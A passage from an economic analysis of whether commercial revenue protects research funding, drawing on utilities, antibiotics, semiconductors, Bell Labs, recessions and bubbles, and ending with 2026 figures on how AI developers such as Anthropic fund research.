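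From 2005, Britain's energy regulator allowed local electricity network companies to recover up to 90% of their innovation spending from customers, with a limit of 1% of turnover. Their R&D, which had fallen to very low levels after privatisation in 1990, then rose strongly. *Why and How to Subsidise Energy R+D* (Jamasb and Pollitt, 2015) attributes the recovery directly to the regulator. R&D at electricity-generating companies, which compete with one another, didn't recover much. The network companies had been monopolies with secure revenue throughout, so the change was in how much of their research costs they could recover.

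The results of the recovery were less impressive. The companies mostly paid for trials of technology that equipment makers had already developed, and the main British utilities had almost stopped producing patents. Other firms did better, and Jamasb and Pollitt (2011) found in *Electricity sector liberalisation and innovation* that British electricity patents in renewable and other non-nuclear technologies increased after the market opened.

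Equipment makers also kept the European total from falling further. Electricity suppliers' R&D fell from €3.8 billion in 1985 to €1.1 billion in 2004, in 2004 prices, but equipment makers spent about €7.9 billion in both years. Total spending, including government and EU money, fell by about a third. A turbine maker can win orders with a better turbine, so it had a reason to do research that electricity suppliers did not have.

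### Antibiotics: a product that doctors try not to use

Unlike utilities, pharmaceutical companies can patent what they discover, and according to the 2005 article by Kammen and Nemet they were spending ten times as much on R&D as energy companies. Yet most large pharmaceutical companies have given up antibiotic research, even though every hospital uses antibiotics. AstraZeneca, Sanofi and Novartis were among those that left in the second half of the 2010s. They had plenty of revenue but expected to earn more from research on other diseases.

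Cheap old antibiotics still cure most infections. Bacteria become resistant to a drug faster when it is used often, so doctors reserve new antibiotics for patients the old ones cannot help. Those patients usually take the drug for a week or two, whereas someone with diabetes may take a drug for decades. Hospitals are also used to paying very little for antibiotics.

If 3,000 patients a year needed a new antibiotic at $4,000 each, it would bring in $12 million a year. That would have to cover the original research, the further trials that regulators require, manufacturing and sales staff. A drug for a chronic disease, taken by 100,000 patients at the same price, would bring in $400 million.

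The Californian company Achaogen won US approval in June 2018 for plazomicin, an antibiotic for serious urinary tract infections. It sold less than $1 million of the drug that year and filed for bankruptcy in April 2019. The research had succeeded, and patents protected the drug from copying. But hospitals pay only for the doses they use, although they benefit from having a reserve antibiotic available even in years when no patient needs it, so Achaogen could not charge for most of the value it had created.

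Subscription payments are an attempt to fix this. In 2022 England's health service agreed to pay a fixed yearly fee of up to £10 million for each of two antibiotics, regardless of how much doctors prescribed, and Britain has since widened the scheme. One country's fees are too small to pay for a new drug. Members of the US Congress first introduced a bill for similar payments, the PASTEUR Act, in 2020, but it had not passed by the end of 2025. The World Health Organization counted 90 antibacterial medicines in clinical development in 2025, down from 97 in 2023, and considered only 15 of them innovative. Counts of drugs and companies show that large sales of old antibiotics have not given companies much reason to develop new ones, but they do not measure research budgets and so cannot show whether spending fell by half.

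### Semiconductors: research through two slumps

Chip makers have much less secure revenue than utilities. Worldwide semiconductor sales fell by about a third in 2001, from roughly $204 billion to $139 billion, and by about 9% in 2009. Intel, then the largest chip maker, kept its research going through both slumps.

| Intel, $ billion | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
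| Revenue | 33.7 | 26.5 | 26.8 | 37.6 | 35.1 | 43.6 |
| R&D | 3.9 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 6.6 |

Intel's revenue fell by 21% in 2001 and its net profit by almost 90%, but it cut R&D spending by only about 3%. By 2002 that spending had passed its earlier level, although sales were still depressed. Lucent also protected its R&D in 2001, but then cut it by more than half in two years. Its sales fell much further than Intel's, and it was losing money, whereas Intel made a profit even in 2001. Intel could therefore afford to keep funding research, and its record probably makes research funding across the industry look more secure than it was. Qimonda, a German maker of memory chips, filed for insolvency in January 2009, and that same year AMD, Intel's main rival in processors, spun off its factories and concentrated on design.

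Intel also had a strong reason to keep researching. For decades, the industry released a new generation of chips every two years or so, with about twice as many transistors in the same area. Customers who wanted speed or low cost then moved to the new chips, and the old ones lost most of their value. Developing a generation takes several years, so a company that stopped research in 2001 would have saved money during the slump but had little to sell when demand returned.

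In these conditions the replacement effect almost disappears, because rivals would soon take most of the old product's profit anyway. Suppose a chip maker's profit is $100 million a year and would fall to $20 million within a few years if it stopped research. If research would raise its profit to $120 million, the gain is $100 million a year, five times the $20 million that Arrow's secure monopoly would gain from the same improvement. Even research that only kept its profit at $100 million would be worth $80 million a year.

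Patents were long weak in the semiconductor industry, which should have discouraged research if all that mattered was a firm's ability to capture the profits from its own inventions. Bessen and Maskin (1999) explain that firms still had reason to do research because each advance in chip technology builds on the one before, and firms that try different approaches improve the industry's chances of finding the next one. A firm loses some profit when rivals copy its design, but it can gain more later by building on what they add. Bessen and Maskin tested the idea on software, where the law began to allow stronger patents in the 1980s. If copying had been holding research back, R&D should have risen relative to sales at the firms that took out patents, but it didn't.

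### Demand for the product and demand for its improvement

Some of a firm's profit comes from customers who would keep paying for its product even if it never changed, and the rest depends on improving the product. A rough measure of the second part is the profit the firm would lose over the next few years if it closed its laboratory. An electric utility would lose very little. A company selling old antibiotics would also lose little, because doctors would go on prescribing them. A leading chip maker would lose most of its business. People who argue that revenue protects research usually offer evidence only of demand for the existing product. Fenollosa, for example, predicts that today's AI models would stay useful for decades without improvement.

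High switching costs protect a supplier's revenue in a slump, but they can also discourage research. Shapiro points out that if customers find it expensive to switch suppliers, a better product wins few sales, and firms have less reason to develop one. Suppose a bank has built its back office around one company's language model, and moving to another would cost it $50 million. A rival would have to offer an improvement worth more than that to win the contract, and the present supplier could fall behind by almost as much without losing it.

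A bank that depends on language models but can change suppliers in a week gives AI developers a much stronger reason to keep researching than a bank tied to one supplier. It will keep buying from some developer, but each developer risks losing it to a competitor. This incentive depends heavily on how closely AI developers compete. Easy switching is not enough by itself, however. When electricity customers gained a choice of supplier, utilities still cut their research, because none of them could offer better electricity than the others.

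## Whether the surviving research is long-term research

Intel kept its R&D budget through two slumps, but a budget total doesn't show what the money pays for. A chip maker can spend the same amount on next year's chip or on physics that it may not use for twenty years. The fourth premise of the argument from revenue is that firms pay for the research the field needs, which can be false even if nobody cuts a budget.

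### Research and development

Governments classify R&D using the definitions in the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*. Basic research seeks new knowledge with no particular use in view. Applied research seeks new knowledge for a specific practical aim. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to create or improve products and processes. In optical fibre, for example, studying how glass scatters light is basic research, looking for a glass clear enough to carry telephone calls is applied research, and designing a cable that can lie on the seabed is experimental development.

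Suppose a company spends its R&D budget as follows:

| $ million, after inflation | Year 1 | Year 5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 15 | 6 | −60% |
| Applied research | 25 | 24 | −4% |
| Development | 60 | 100 | +67% |
| Total R&D | 100 | 130 | +30% |

The company could truthfully announce record R&D spending even though its basic research budget has fallen by more than half, as deep a cut as in a funding collapse.

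Basic research and long-term research overlap but are not the same. The Bell System spent many years on the vacuum tube amplifier, with the specific aim of carrying telephone calls across America. The share of a budget that goes to basic research is therefore only a rough guide to how far ahead a company is looking.

### The former Bell laboratories

In 1970 company researchers wrote about 70% of the papers in *IEEE Transactions on Communications*, arguably the leading journal in its field, according to the National Research Council. In 2003 they wrote about 7%. The growth in university publishing can't explain most of the fall. For every 70 papers companies wrote in 1970, universities wrote about 30. If company output had stayed the same, universities would have had to increase that 30 to 930 to bring the companies' share down to 7%.

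Researchers and outside observers told the Council that 80 to 90% of the work at the former Bell laboratories had become short-term, meaning it was expected to pay off within a couple of years, or even a couple of months. The Council could not check this against company records, because the companies kept their research decisions secret and had no detailed historical data.

A reviewer of the Council's report objected that companies increasingly document their research in patents and technical standards instead of papers. The Council thought it much more likely that long-term research had really declined. Still, the objection has some force, because Michael Noll's figures show that these companies had more researchers in 2001 than in 1981 and spent more on R&D, at least before adjusting for inflation. The two explanations also overlap, since a short-term project is more likely to end in a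 patent than in a journal article. The severe telecom slump in 2003 may also explain part of the fall in papers. The testimony makes a shift to short-term work likely, but nobody measured its size.

The National Research Council expected the damage to appear late, because companies could rely for years on discoveries from the Bell era. It credits that era's long-term research with the Unix operating system and Karmarkar's algorithm, a method for solving large planning problems. In 2006 it warned that the United States might run out of new ideas in telecommunications within ten years. Mobile networks have since gone through two more generations, so customers kept getting improvements, although foreign companies did much of the work.

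The Council also worried about who would redesign whole networks, which AT&T had once been able to do by itself. After the breakup, each supplier could improve its own equipment, but nobody was responsible for the whole network. Cable television companies solved a similar problem by setting up a joint laboratory, CableLabs, which helped them turn one-way television systems into two-way networks.

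### The decline of science in large companies

In *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018) looked for the same change across American industry. Their sample was 4,608 listed companies that did R&D and had at least one patent between 1980 and 2006, which they matched to 452,297 scientific papers with at least one company author. They used papers to measure research and patents to measure development.

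Companies typically published about 20% fewer papers each decade. Those already publishing in the early 1980s cut back by about 25%, from roughly 19 papers a year to 14. The decline was almost entirely in the more influential work. Output in the top quarter of journals fell by nearly a third per decade, while output in the bottom quarter barely changed. IBM published 594 papers in 1981, 1,212 in 1992 and 602 in 2006, while its yearly patents rose from 384 in 1980 to 3,626 in 2006.

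The evidence suggests that companies cut back on science rather than continuing it without publishing. A company worried about secrets would hold back applied work first, but the decline was steepest in the leading journals, which carry more basic work. Arora and colleagues also studied 26,884 takeovers and found that in the earlier years buyers paid more for companies with a record of scientific papers. In the later years this premium had disappeared, while the premium for patents had not fallen. Buyers who valued the science but wanted to keep it secret would still have paid for it. Only 836 of the acquired companies had published anything, so this test uses far less data than the total suggests. But official spending figures also suggest a cutback, with basic and applied research falling from 28% of corporate R&D in 1985 to 21% in 2009.

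Arora and colleagues tentatively conclude that companies produced less science mainly because it became less valuable to them, and less because costs rose. At companies with established research programmes, each paper was associated with about $900,000 of extra stock-market value in the 1980s, but only about $295,000 a decade later. This fits a fall in demand for research. Rising costs would also have reduced output, but they should have made existing research more valuable, just as rising building costs raise the value of existing houses.

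Science seems to have remained useful to companies. Patents from companies that published research cited scientific papers more often than before, and the papers they cited were no older. But companies had less reason to produce science themselves. Xerox's laboratory invented the graphical user interface, for example, while Apple and Microsoft made the money from it.

The causes are less certain. *Killing the Golden Goose?* (2015), an earlier version of the study by Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, linked the decline to globalisation and to companies focusing on fewer lines of business. A company with a narrow range of products is less likely to have a use for an unexpected discovery. The 2018 version lists these among several possible causes, along with investors' demand for quick profits, but does not test them. Stock-market pressure is unlikely to be the main cause, because unlisted European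 companies cut their publications about as fast as listed ones.

The number of papers companies publish is also an unreliable measure of their research budgets. Energy companies published more over the period, even though private energy R&D fell steeply for much of it. Drug companies also published more, though companies in both industries published less in leading journals. Research fell as a share of American business R&D, but spending on it still grew slowly after inflation. Large companies changed what they worked on, but funding for business research as a whole did not collapse.

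### Whether universities and start-ups took over

Other organisations may have taken over the work that large companies gave up. Companies with more than 10,000 employees accounted for 73% of American R&D that was not federally funded in 1985, but 51% in 2008. In a survey that Arora and colleagues cite, 49% of innovating American firms said their most important new product came from an outside source. *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora and Belenzon, 2023) gives the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19 as an example. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania did some of the foundational work, start-ups including BioNTech and Moderna developed ways to deliver the vaccine safely, and Pfizer handled testing, production and distribution.

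National figures give this view some support. *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, a release from the US government's science statistics agency, NCSES, reports that basic research made up 15% of American R&D in 2023, up from 9% in 1953. NCSES warns in *U.S. R&D expenditures, by type of R&D* (2026) that small changes in the series may mean nothing, because it altered its questionnaires before 2010. But the increase since 1953 is large, and it runs in the opposite direction from the change at large companies.

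Universities and start-ups cannot replace every kind of corporate research. A university may have little contact with the companies that could use its results, and a start-up may lack the money or the range of skills for a large project. A start-up that can't sell itself on its science alone also has to survive until it has patents or a product.

Who pays for the replacement matters to the argument from revenue. Universities get much of their research money from governments, and Moderna benefited from substantial public research funding. If such organisations keep a field's long-term work going, public money is protecting the field, at least in part. But the federal government's share of basic research funding has fallen, according to a National Science Foundation summary of national R&D trends. Businesses and other funders therefore pay for a larger share than before, and large companies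 may be less reluctant to fund basic research than they were in 2006.

### How a successful method narrows a field

A field can also lose long-term work without any manager cutting it. When one method succeeds, most new researchers choose it because it has the best software, the most jobs and plenty of reviewers who understand it. Companies then design equipment for it. Alternatives may look worse than they are because fewer people work on them and they have to run on equipment designed for the main method. These choices are sensible individually, but together they may leave the field with no alternative ready if the main method stops improving. When AI researchers gave up on expert systems, they could turn to neural networks and statistical learning because other people had been working on them.

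A group of researchers can grow even as its share of the field shrinks. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 work on alternatives to the main method. If the field grows to 3,000 and 300 of them work on alternatives, that group has gained 100 people, although its share has fallen from 20% to 10%.

### Narrowing in AI research

In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much 2.5 million papers in five disciplines differ from one another. Their measure is 1 if two papers have no words in common and 0 if their words overlap completely. In computer science the average fell almost in a straight line from 2015 to 2025, while in mathematics and physics it stayed flat. The decline began years before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021, so chatbots that help write papers did not start it. Bekkerman and colleagues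 attribute it to computer scientists converging on deep learning and generative AI.

Part of the decline may have simpler causes. If AI papers make up more of computer science, two papers picked at random are more likely to both be about AI, even if AI research is as varied as ever. Computer science papers also increasingly follow the same format. In medicine and biology, an apparent loss of variety came largely from standard wording about licences and authors' contributions.

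Counts of conference papers show more directly what happened to other subjects. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) sorted 80,814 papers from five leading AI conferences by keyword. Papers on language models rose from fewer than 340 in 2022 to 3,720 in 2025, or 19% of the total. Over the same period, the number of other papers nearly doubled, from about 8,400 to about 16,100. Some of those probably involve language models too, but research on other subjects has not disappeared.

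The losses are in particular subjects. At ACL, a conference on language processing, several older problems, such as working out which sense of a word a writer intends, now attract the same number of papers as before or fewer. Research on new alternatives is growing but remains small. Papers on state space models, which might replace the transformer design behind most language models, rose from 3 in 2023 to 42 in 2025, still only about 0.2% of that year's total.

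Theory's share of papers has also fallen, but the number of theoretical papers has grown. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used a language model to classify 56,800 papers from five conferences, three of which Khanbayov and Kurban also covered. Theoretical papers fell from 10% of the total in 2014 to 6% in 2024. The total grew tenfold in that time, so the number of theoretical papers rose from about 120 to about 720.

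### What companies publish about AI

Coakley and colleagues also found that the share of experimental papers with a company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has since fallen. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found that the share of papers acknowledging company funding also fell, from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022. But *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports that the share of papers involving collaboration with industry has grown in most branches of AI. The studies cover different conferences, and joint papers can become more common while companies publish less alone.

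Companies still publish a great deal. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counts 1,425 company papers on foundation models, which are large models with many uses, against 4,851 from universities. Google and Microsoft published more of these papers than any single university.

Secrecy is a more convincing explanation here than it was for American industry before 2006. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may have become more reluctant to publish the work closest to their products, and that much of what they still publish may be essentially academic research. If so, the published papers make company research look more long-term than it is. They can't show how much of the unpublished work is meant to go beyond current methods.

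The published work suggests that companies stay closer to current methods than universities do. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) found that companies worked on a narrower range of topics, concentrating on language, vision and the hardware for deep learning. Gnewuch and Ruas found that company-funded papers cited recent work more and older work less. A narrow range of topics can still produce important ideas. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which papers from industrial teams were more likely to be highly cited and disruptive, meaning that they change the direction of later research.

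A field can therefore keep its budget but lose the research that would produce its next methods. There is good evidence that large American companies moved from research towards development. The evidence that any field ran short of new methods as a result is weak, because universities, start-ups and foreign companies kept supplying them. In AI, the main alternatives to language models have probably shrunk as a share of the field without losing researchers. They could still lose researchers if total funding fell and laboratories protected their work on language models, which earn their revenue.

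## What distinguishes fields whose funding lasted

Intel kept its research budget through two slumps, while Lucent cut its R&D by more than half and American utilities cut theirs by about a third. All of them had paying customers, so revenue alone cannot explain the difference. Comparing the six episodes suggests possible explanations, but six cases are too few to be sure. Studies that follow thousands of firms through several recessions are a better test of some of them.

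### The six episodes compared

The scores below describe each episode just before its research budgets came under pressure. "Partly" covers mixed cases. A question mark after a score means that it is uncertain, and a question mark alone means that there is too little evidence to give one. A "Yes" means the following:

- Internal finance: the firms' own cash flow covered the research.
- Final users: most revenue came from customers who would have bought as much without expanding.
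- Improvement sells: a better product would have won or protected a large part of the firms' profits.
- Gains kept: whoever paid for the research could keep most of its value or pass on its cost.
- Low debt: neither the firms nor their main customers had large debts or other payments that they could not postpone.
- Public funding: a government paid for a large share of the research, for reasons that did not depend on the companies' success.

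| | Internal finance | Final users | Improvement sells | Gains kept | Low debt | Public funding | Fall in research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young high-tech firms, 2000–02 | No | Partly ? | Yes ? | Partly ? | Yes | ? | 30% at the median firm, as a share of assets |
| Telecom equipment, 2001–03 | Partly | No | Yes ? | Partly ? | No | No | 58% at Lucent; 34% of R&D staff at Ericsson |
| Expert systems, late 1980s | No | Partly | Partly ? | No | ? | Partly ? | 42% in DARPA's funding ? |
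| US electricity, 1990s | Yes | Yes | No | No | ? | Yes | 33% at utilities by 1996 |
| Antibiotics, 2010s | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | ? | Partly ? | Unknown; most large companies left |
| Semiconductors, 2001 and 2009 | Yes | Partly ? | Yes | Partly | ? | Partly ? | 3% at Intel in 2001, none in 2009 |

Some of these scores depend on which firms represent the field. The antibiotics row describes large drug companies, and start-ups such as Achaogen would get a "No" for internal finance. The semiconductor row is based on Intel, the strongest company in its industry. Lucent gets a "Partly" because it reported profits in 1999 and 2000 while its operations used up cash.

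The declines in the last column aren't comparable because they cover a typical firm, single companies, one public agency and a whole industry. The electricity figure also stops early. Sanyal and Cohen put the total decline after restructuring at 79%. They found that R&D recovered for a time once utilities could see what the new system would look like, then fell again when the laws passed.

No single feature explains which fields kept their funding. Utilities and large drug companies could pay for research out of their own profits and sold to final users, but they still cut it. Young high-tech firms and telecom suppliers had good reason to improve their products, but they ran out of money. Only Intel clearly had both the profits to fund research and products that sold because they improved. This makes sense, because a firm needs both money for research and a reason to spend it there.

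The match could still be luck. Suppose neither feature matters, and each of the other five episodes had an even chance of having each one. The chance that a given episode lacks at least one of the two is 3/4, so the chance that all five do is (3/4)⁵, or about 24%. Any two features that Intel had would set it apart about one time in four. Picking the two features after seeing the scores makes a lucky match even more likely.

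Evidence from outside the table partly supports this. Established high-tech firms had profits and competitors in 2001, and their research barely fell in the crash that hit the young firms. The three state-owned electricity companies that kept up their R&D are an exception, since better electricity would not have won them customers. An owner's own reasons for wanting research can apparently take the place of the commercial motive.

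Six cases are too few to separate the possible explanations. Intel was the largest chip maker as well as a profitable one, so its size may have mattered more than its profits. Telecom carriers stopped expanding around the time their debts became unmanageable, and nobody can say how much they would have ordered without the debts. The low-debt feature has a score in only two rows, which is too few to judge it.

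Changes within one industry can be more informative than comparisons between industries. R&D at Britain's electricity network companies rose once they could charge most of its cost to customers, and this increase is better evidence for the "gains kept" feature than any row of the table.

### How the choice of cases can mislead

Most of these episodes are well known because something went wrong. Studying only such cases, which researchers call selecting on the outcome, can make collapse look much more common than it is. Suppose that 40 of 100 research fields depend on investors and 60 on their own profits, and that 10 of the first group and 3 of the second suffer a funding collapse. Someone who studies only the 13 fields whose funding collapsed will correctly find that 77% of them depended on investors. They will miss the 30 of 40 investor-funded fields that survived, because those fields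 had no funding crisis for anyone to write about.

The six episodes can therefore show that commercial revenue does not guarantee research funding, since one counterexample is enough, but not how often funding collapses despite revenue.

Hindsight also affects the scores. In 2000, almost anyone in telecom would have said that better equipment would sell. By 2002, carriers had more capacity than they could use, and a historian who starts from the collapse might well score the same feature "No". The score for public funding of expert systems has a similar problem. DARPA had supported AI since the 1960s, so in 1986 it looked like a dependable funder, and the "Partly" in the table is based in part on knowing that it wasn't.

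In *Liberalisation and R&D in network industries*, Jamasb and Pollitt (2008) reviewed economic research on competition and innovation and concluded that the decline in electricity R&D could have been predicted. They were writing after the decline, when it was easier to tell which theories to consult. The research managers who told Congress's auditors that they expected further cuts are better evidence that the decline was predictable, because they made their forecast in advance. A fairer table would use scores from people who read only documents from before the fall and didn't know what happened next in each field.

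### What happens to R&D in recessions

Studies of the business cycle largely avoid selecting on the outcome, because they include firms whose research grew as well as firms whose research shrank. According to Eberly and Crouzet (2026), in *R&D Uncertainty and Cycles*, R&D is only mildly procyclical, meaning that it tends to rise in booms and fall in recessions, while investment in equipment and buildings is among the most cyclical parts of the economy. They suggest that uncertainty leads firms to delay building factories but may encourage research, since experiments can reduce the uncertainty.

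Firms may even have reason to do more research in a recession, because they lose less by moving people from production to research when sales are slow. In *Credit constraints and the cyclicality of R&D investment: Evidence from France*, Berman, Aghion and colleagues (2012) followed 13,000 French firms from 1994 to 2004 and found that R&D was countercyclical at firms that could borrow freely. It became procyclical as credit limits tightened, and at the more constrained firms it fell sharply in recessions. Credit limits had this effect only in industries that rely heavily on external finance or have few tangible assets to offer a lender.

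The kind of finance seems to matter too. Brown, Martinsson and Petersen (2010), in *Do Financing Constraints Matter for R&D?*, studied firms in 16 European countries between 1995 and 2007. Cash flow and share sales had a strong effect on R&D, mainly at young and small firms, while access to debt had no important effect. The link with cash flow was close to zero until the researchers accounted for firms' use of their savings, which may be why several earlier European studies found little effect. Young firms often held two or three times their yearly R&D spending in cash.

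This finding is hard to reconcile with the French result, in which credit matters a great deal. A firm that banks turn away may also be short of money from every other source, so a credit limit could be a sign of general financial trouble. Both studies still find that firms with less money available do less research in hard times.

*Growth, Slowdowns, and Recoveries* (Bianchi, Kung and Morales, 2014) compares the American recessions of 2001 and 2008 using a model of the whole economy. Relative to the size of each recession, R&D fell considerably more in 2001, when firms lost share finance, than in 2008, when they lost loans. When the model included only the disruption to share finance from 2000 onwards, it reproduced most of the slowdown in the growth of knowledge. However, the model assumes that firms can borrow against equipment but not against knowledge, so the difference between the two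 recessions partly follows from that assumption.

*On the Timing of Innovation in Stochastic Schumpeterian Growth Models* (Barlevy, 2004) is the main challenge to the idea that a firm's own money protects its research. Barlevy looked separately at listed American companies with at least $50 million in cash, roughly the richest fifth, and at those with a net worth of at least $150 million. R&D growth at these companies followed the economy more closely than at listed companies in general, and it fell in every recession.

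In *On the Cyclicality of Research and Development*, Barlevy (2007) argues that firms concentrate R&D in booms because rivals soon build on a new idea. An inventor therefore earns most of the profit in the first few years and wants those years to be good ones. Suppose booms and slumps alternate every two years, and a new product earns $30 million a year in a boom and $10 million in a slump. If rivals overtake it after two years, the inventor earns $60 million by launching at the start of a boom and $20 million by launching at the start of a slump. If the inventor could keep the market for 20 years, the total would be $400 million either way, and timing would hardly matter. Barlevy estimates that concentrating R&D in booms makes the social cost of business cycles three times as large as the economist Robert Lucas had estimated when counting only people's dislike of risk. He accepts that some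 concentration may be desirable but thinks there is probably too much.

Tests have given this explanation weak support. Fabrizio and Tsolmon (2014), in *An Empirical Examination of the Procyclicality of R&D Investment and Innovation*, tested it first and found that R&D was more procyclical where products became obsolete quickly and patents gave little protection. But they treated missing R&D figures as zeros, which creates false jumps in spending. With better treatment of the missing figures, R&D is still procyclical, but how procyclical it is depends on external finance, not on obsolescence or patents.

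Barlevy's finding also doesn't necessarily mean that companies cut research in recessions, because he measured growth rates. A company whose R&D spending grows by 8% a year in booms and 2% in recessions follows the economy closely without ever making a cut. A firm's own money may therefore prevent a funding collapse even if it doesn't keep research growing steadily.

### Start-ups in downturns

Recessions do more damage to start-ups, which have little money of their own. In *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?* (2020), Howell, Lerner and colleagues examined 2.68 million patents that American firms received between 1976 and 2017. Companies backed by venture capital had 3.6% of them, and in recessions their share fell by 5.6%, to about 3.4%. The number of early-stage deals fell by about 30% and the money invested in them by 39%, while late-stage deals did not change significantly.

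During recessions, patents from early-stage venture-backed companies also became less important and drew less on academic science. They were normally about three times as likely as patents from firms without venture capital to be among the most cited 1%, but only about twice as likely in recessions. Individual companies did not become less inventive, so the change probably came from venture capitalists choosing safer companies. Investors also put a larger share of their money into companies they already backed.

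Howell and colleagues found that companies funded in the six months before a recession largely escaped the decline, presumably because they still had cash. If less promising technology had caused the decline, it would have affected start-ups regardless of when they raised their money. The fall in deals was also similar across most industries, including biotechnology, where demand depends little on the business cycle. *Cycles, Clusters, and VC-Backed Innovation* (2020), a retitled version of the study, traces the effect to early-stage investments in start-up hubs, where venture capitalists take bigger risks during booms.

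The evidence from the Great Depression is more hopeful. *Crisis Innovation* compares places that the Depression hit more and less severely, and finds that local distress caused a sudden, lasting fall in patents from independent technological entrepreneurs. But the number of later citations to their patents did not noticeably change, which suggests that most of the lost inventions were minor.

Patent and deal counts are poor measures of research spending, and venture-backed companies hold so few patents that even a severe fall in their patenting would barely change the national total. These studies are better evidence about the variety of research than about its amount. A recession can leave a field's total spending almost intact while its newest companies and some of its most original work lose their funding.

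### Why a bubble is not a research collapse

Research on share prices covers many more cases. In *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (2018), Alina Sorescu, Sorin Sorescu and colleagues examined 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000. They tested whether shares in the companies behind each innovation rose rapidly and then fell after it reached the market. They found such bubbles in 37 cases (73%). The bubbles were larger when the innovation was more radical, more visible to the public and more useful to other industries.

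*The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, cites this count as evidence that investment bubbles are normal in technology. That is a fair use of it. It would be a mistake to conclude that 73% of major technologies suffer a collapse in research funding, because the study measured share prices and not research budgets. The chance of a research collapse would be:

0.73 × (chance of a collapse after a bubble) + 0.27 × (chance of a collapse without one)

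The study puts the chance of a bubble at 0.73 but doesn't estimate how often a bubble leads to a funding collapse. If one bubble in ten did, and nothing else caused a collapse, the chance of a collapse would be about 7%. If half of them did, it would be about 37%. Collapses can also happen without a bubble, since American utilities cut their research without any boom in their shares.

A fall in share prices may only correct an earlier overvaluation. In *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation*, Haddad, Ho and Loualiche (2022) used over a million patents to estimate that during a bubble an innovation raises its owner's share price by 40% more than later results justify. Firms also raise more share capital during bubbles, possibly on better terms, according to INFORMS's *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018), the publisher's account of the study of 51 innovations. Whether their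 research survives the end of the bubble then depends on how much of that capital they were spending on it.

The 51 innovations are also a selected group, since they all reached the market and became important enough for historians to remember. The group leaves out technologies that lost funding before anyone could sell them.

### Public money as insurance

Governments could protect a field by spending more when companies spend less, but in a recession their tax revenue also falls and their spending on unemployment rises. *Public R&D investment in economic crises* (Pellens, Peters and colleagues, 2024) covers 29 OECD countries from 1995 to 2019. Over the whole period, public R&D spending on average rose and fell with the economy. In recessions it neither rose nor fell systematically, except in the countries that led in innovation, where it rose. Germany, for example, expanded its programmes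 considerably after the 2008 crisis, especially for smaller firms, while Spain and Greece made severe cuts.

These results concern national recessions. If one field loses its investors while the rest of the economy is growing, a government has no general reason to respond. Telecom research got little help from the American government after 2001, even though the United States is a leading innovator.

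In European electricity, public and private R&D funding fell together. Jamasb and Pollitt report that between 1985 and 2004, suppliers cut their R&D by 72% and national governments cut theirs by 59%, from €4.7 billion to €1.9 billion in 2004 prices. EU funding fell by 24%. Government spending on energy R&D later recovered, and by 2010 it was above its 1990 level in every country they charted. They link the recovery to higher energy prices and environmental concern. It came too late to keep the laboratories of the 1990s open, and the main British utilities' own research on generation did not recover much.

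Commercial revenue and public funding also weakened together in expert systems, because the companies' failures helped erode DARPA's confidence in the field. Public funding gives a field little protection against commercial failure when the funder judges the field by its commercial success.

Steady public funding can help prevent a collapse if it makes up a large enough share of the total. American energy research had a deep cut rather than a collapse after 1990 because public funders, who had paid for about half of it, kept their spending nearly steady. Replacing lost private money is much harder in a field that depends mostly on companies. If companies pay for 80% of the research and halve their spending, the government must triple its own to make up the difference, compared with a 50% increase if companies pay for half.

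### Questions to ask about any field

The evidence supports some of these questions much better than others, so they run from the best supported to the least.

1. Could the firms keep paying for the research if investors stopped giving them money? Studies of thousands of firms in several countries suggest that this matters, and so does the contrast between young and established firms in the dot-com bust. Barlevy's cash-rich companies are the main evidence against it, but he found slower growth in their R&D, which is a much milder problem than a collapse.
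2. Can whoever pays for the research recover the cost? The timing of the cuts in electricity R&D, and of its recovery at British network companies, is strong evidence that this matters, but it comes from a single industry.
3. How much of the research does a government fund, and would it continue if the companies failed? A large and steady public share limits the fall by simple arithmetic. Whether it would stay steady is much harder to predict.
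4. Would customers buy as much if they stopped expanding? The telecom slump shows how badly research can suffer if they wouldn't, but most of the detailed figures come from Lucent.
5. How much profit would the firms lose if they stopped improving the product? Economic theory gives good reasons to think this matters, and Intel, the utilities and the drug companies all fit. With so few cases, the fit could be luck.
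6. Do the firms or their customers owe a lot of money? The evidence conflicts. Access to debt made little difference to R&D at the European firms, but American firms that needed to refinance in 2008 made larger cuts, and the carriers' debts probably deepened the telecom slump.

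## How AI research is paid for in 2026

Four groups pay for AI research in late 2026: AI developers, out of their sales; large technology firms, out of profits from other businesses; outside investors and lenders; and governments. The mix differs greatly between companies. From July to September, Anthropic's sales covered about 97% of its running costs, including research. OpenAI's losses exceeded its revenue.

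### Anthropic's small loss

Anthropic sells access to its Claude models, mostly to businesses that pay by use. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was $17.0 billion, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, and its operating loss was $567 million, or 3.3% of revenue. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports these figures from Anthropic's share listing documents, which the company amended on 2 November. Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion spent on computing rented under short-term contracts, which costs much more than computing under long ones, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

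The company's net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion. But most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes, a kind of debt that holders can exchange for shares, as Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The charge reflected a rise in the notes' value and did not take money away from research.

Figures for the first half of the year show where the revenue went.

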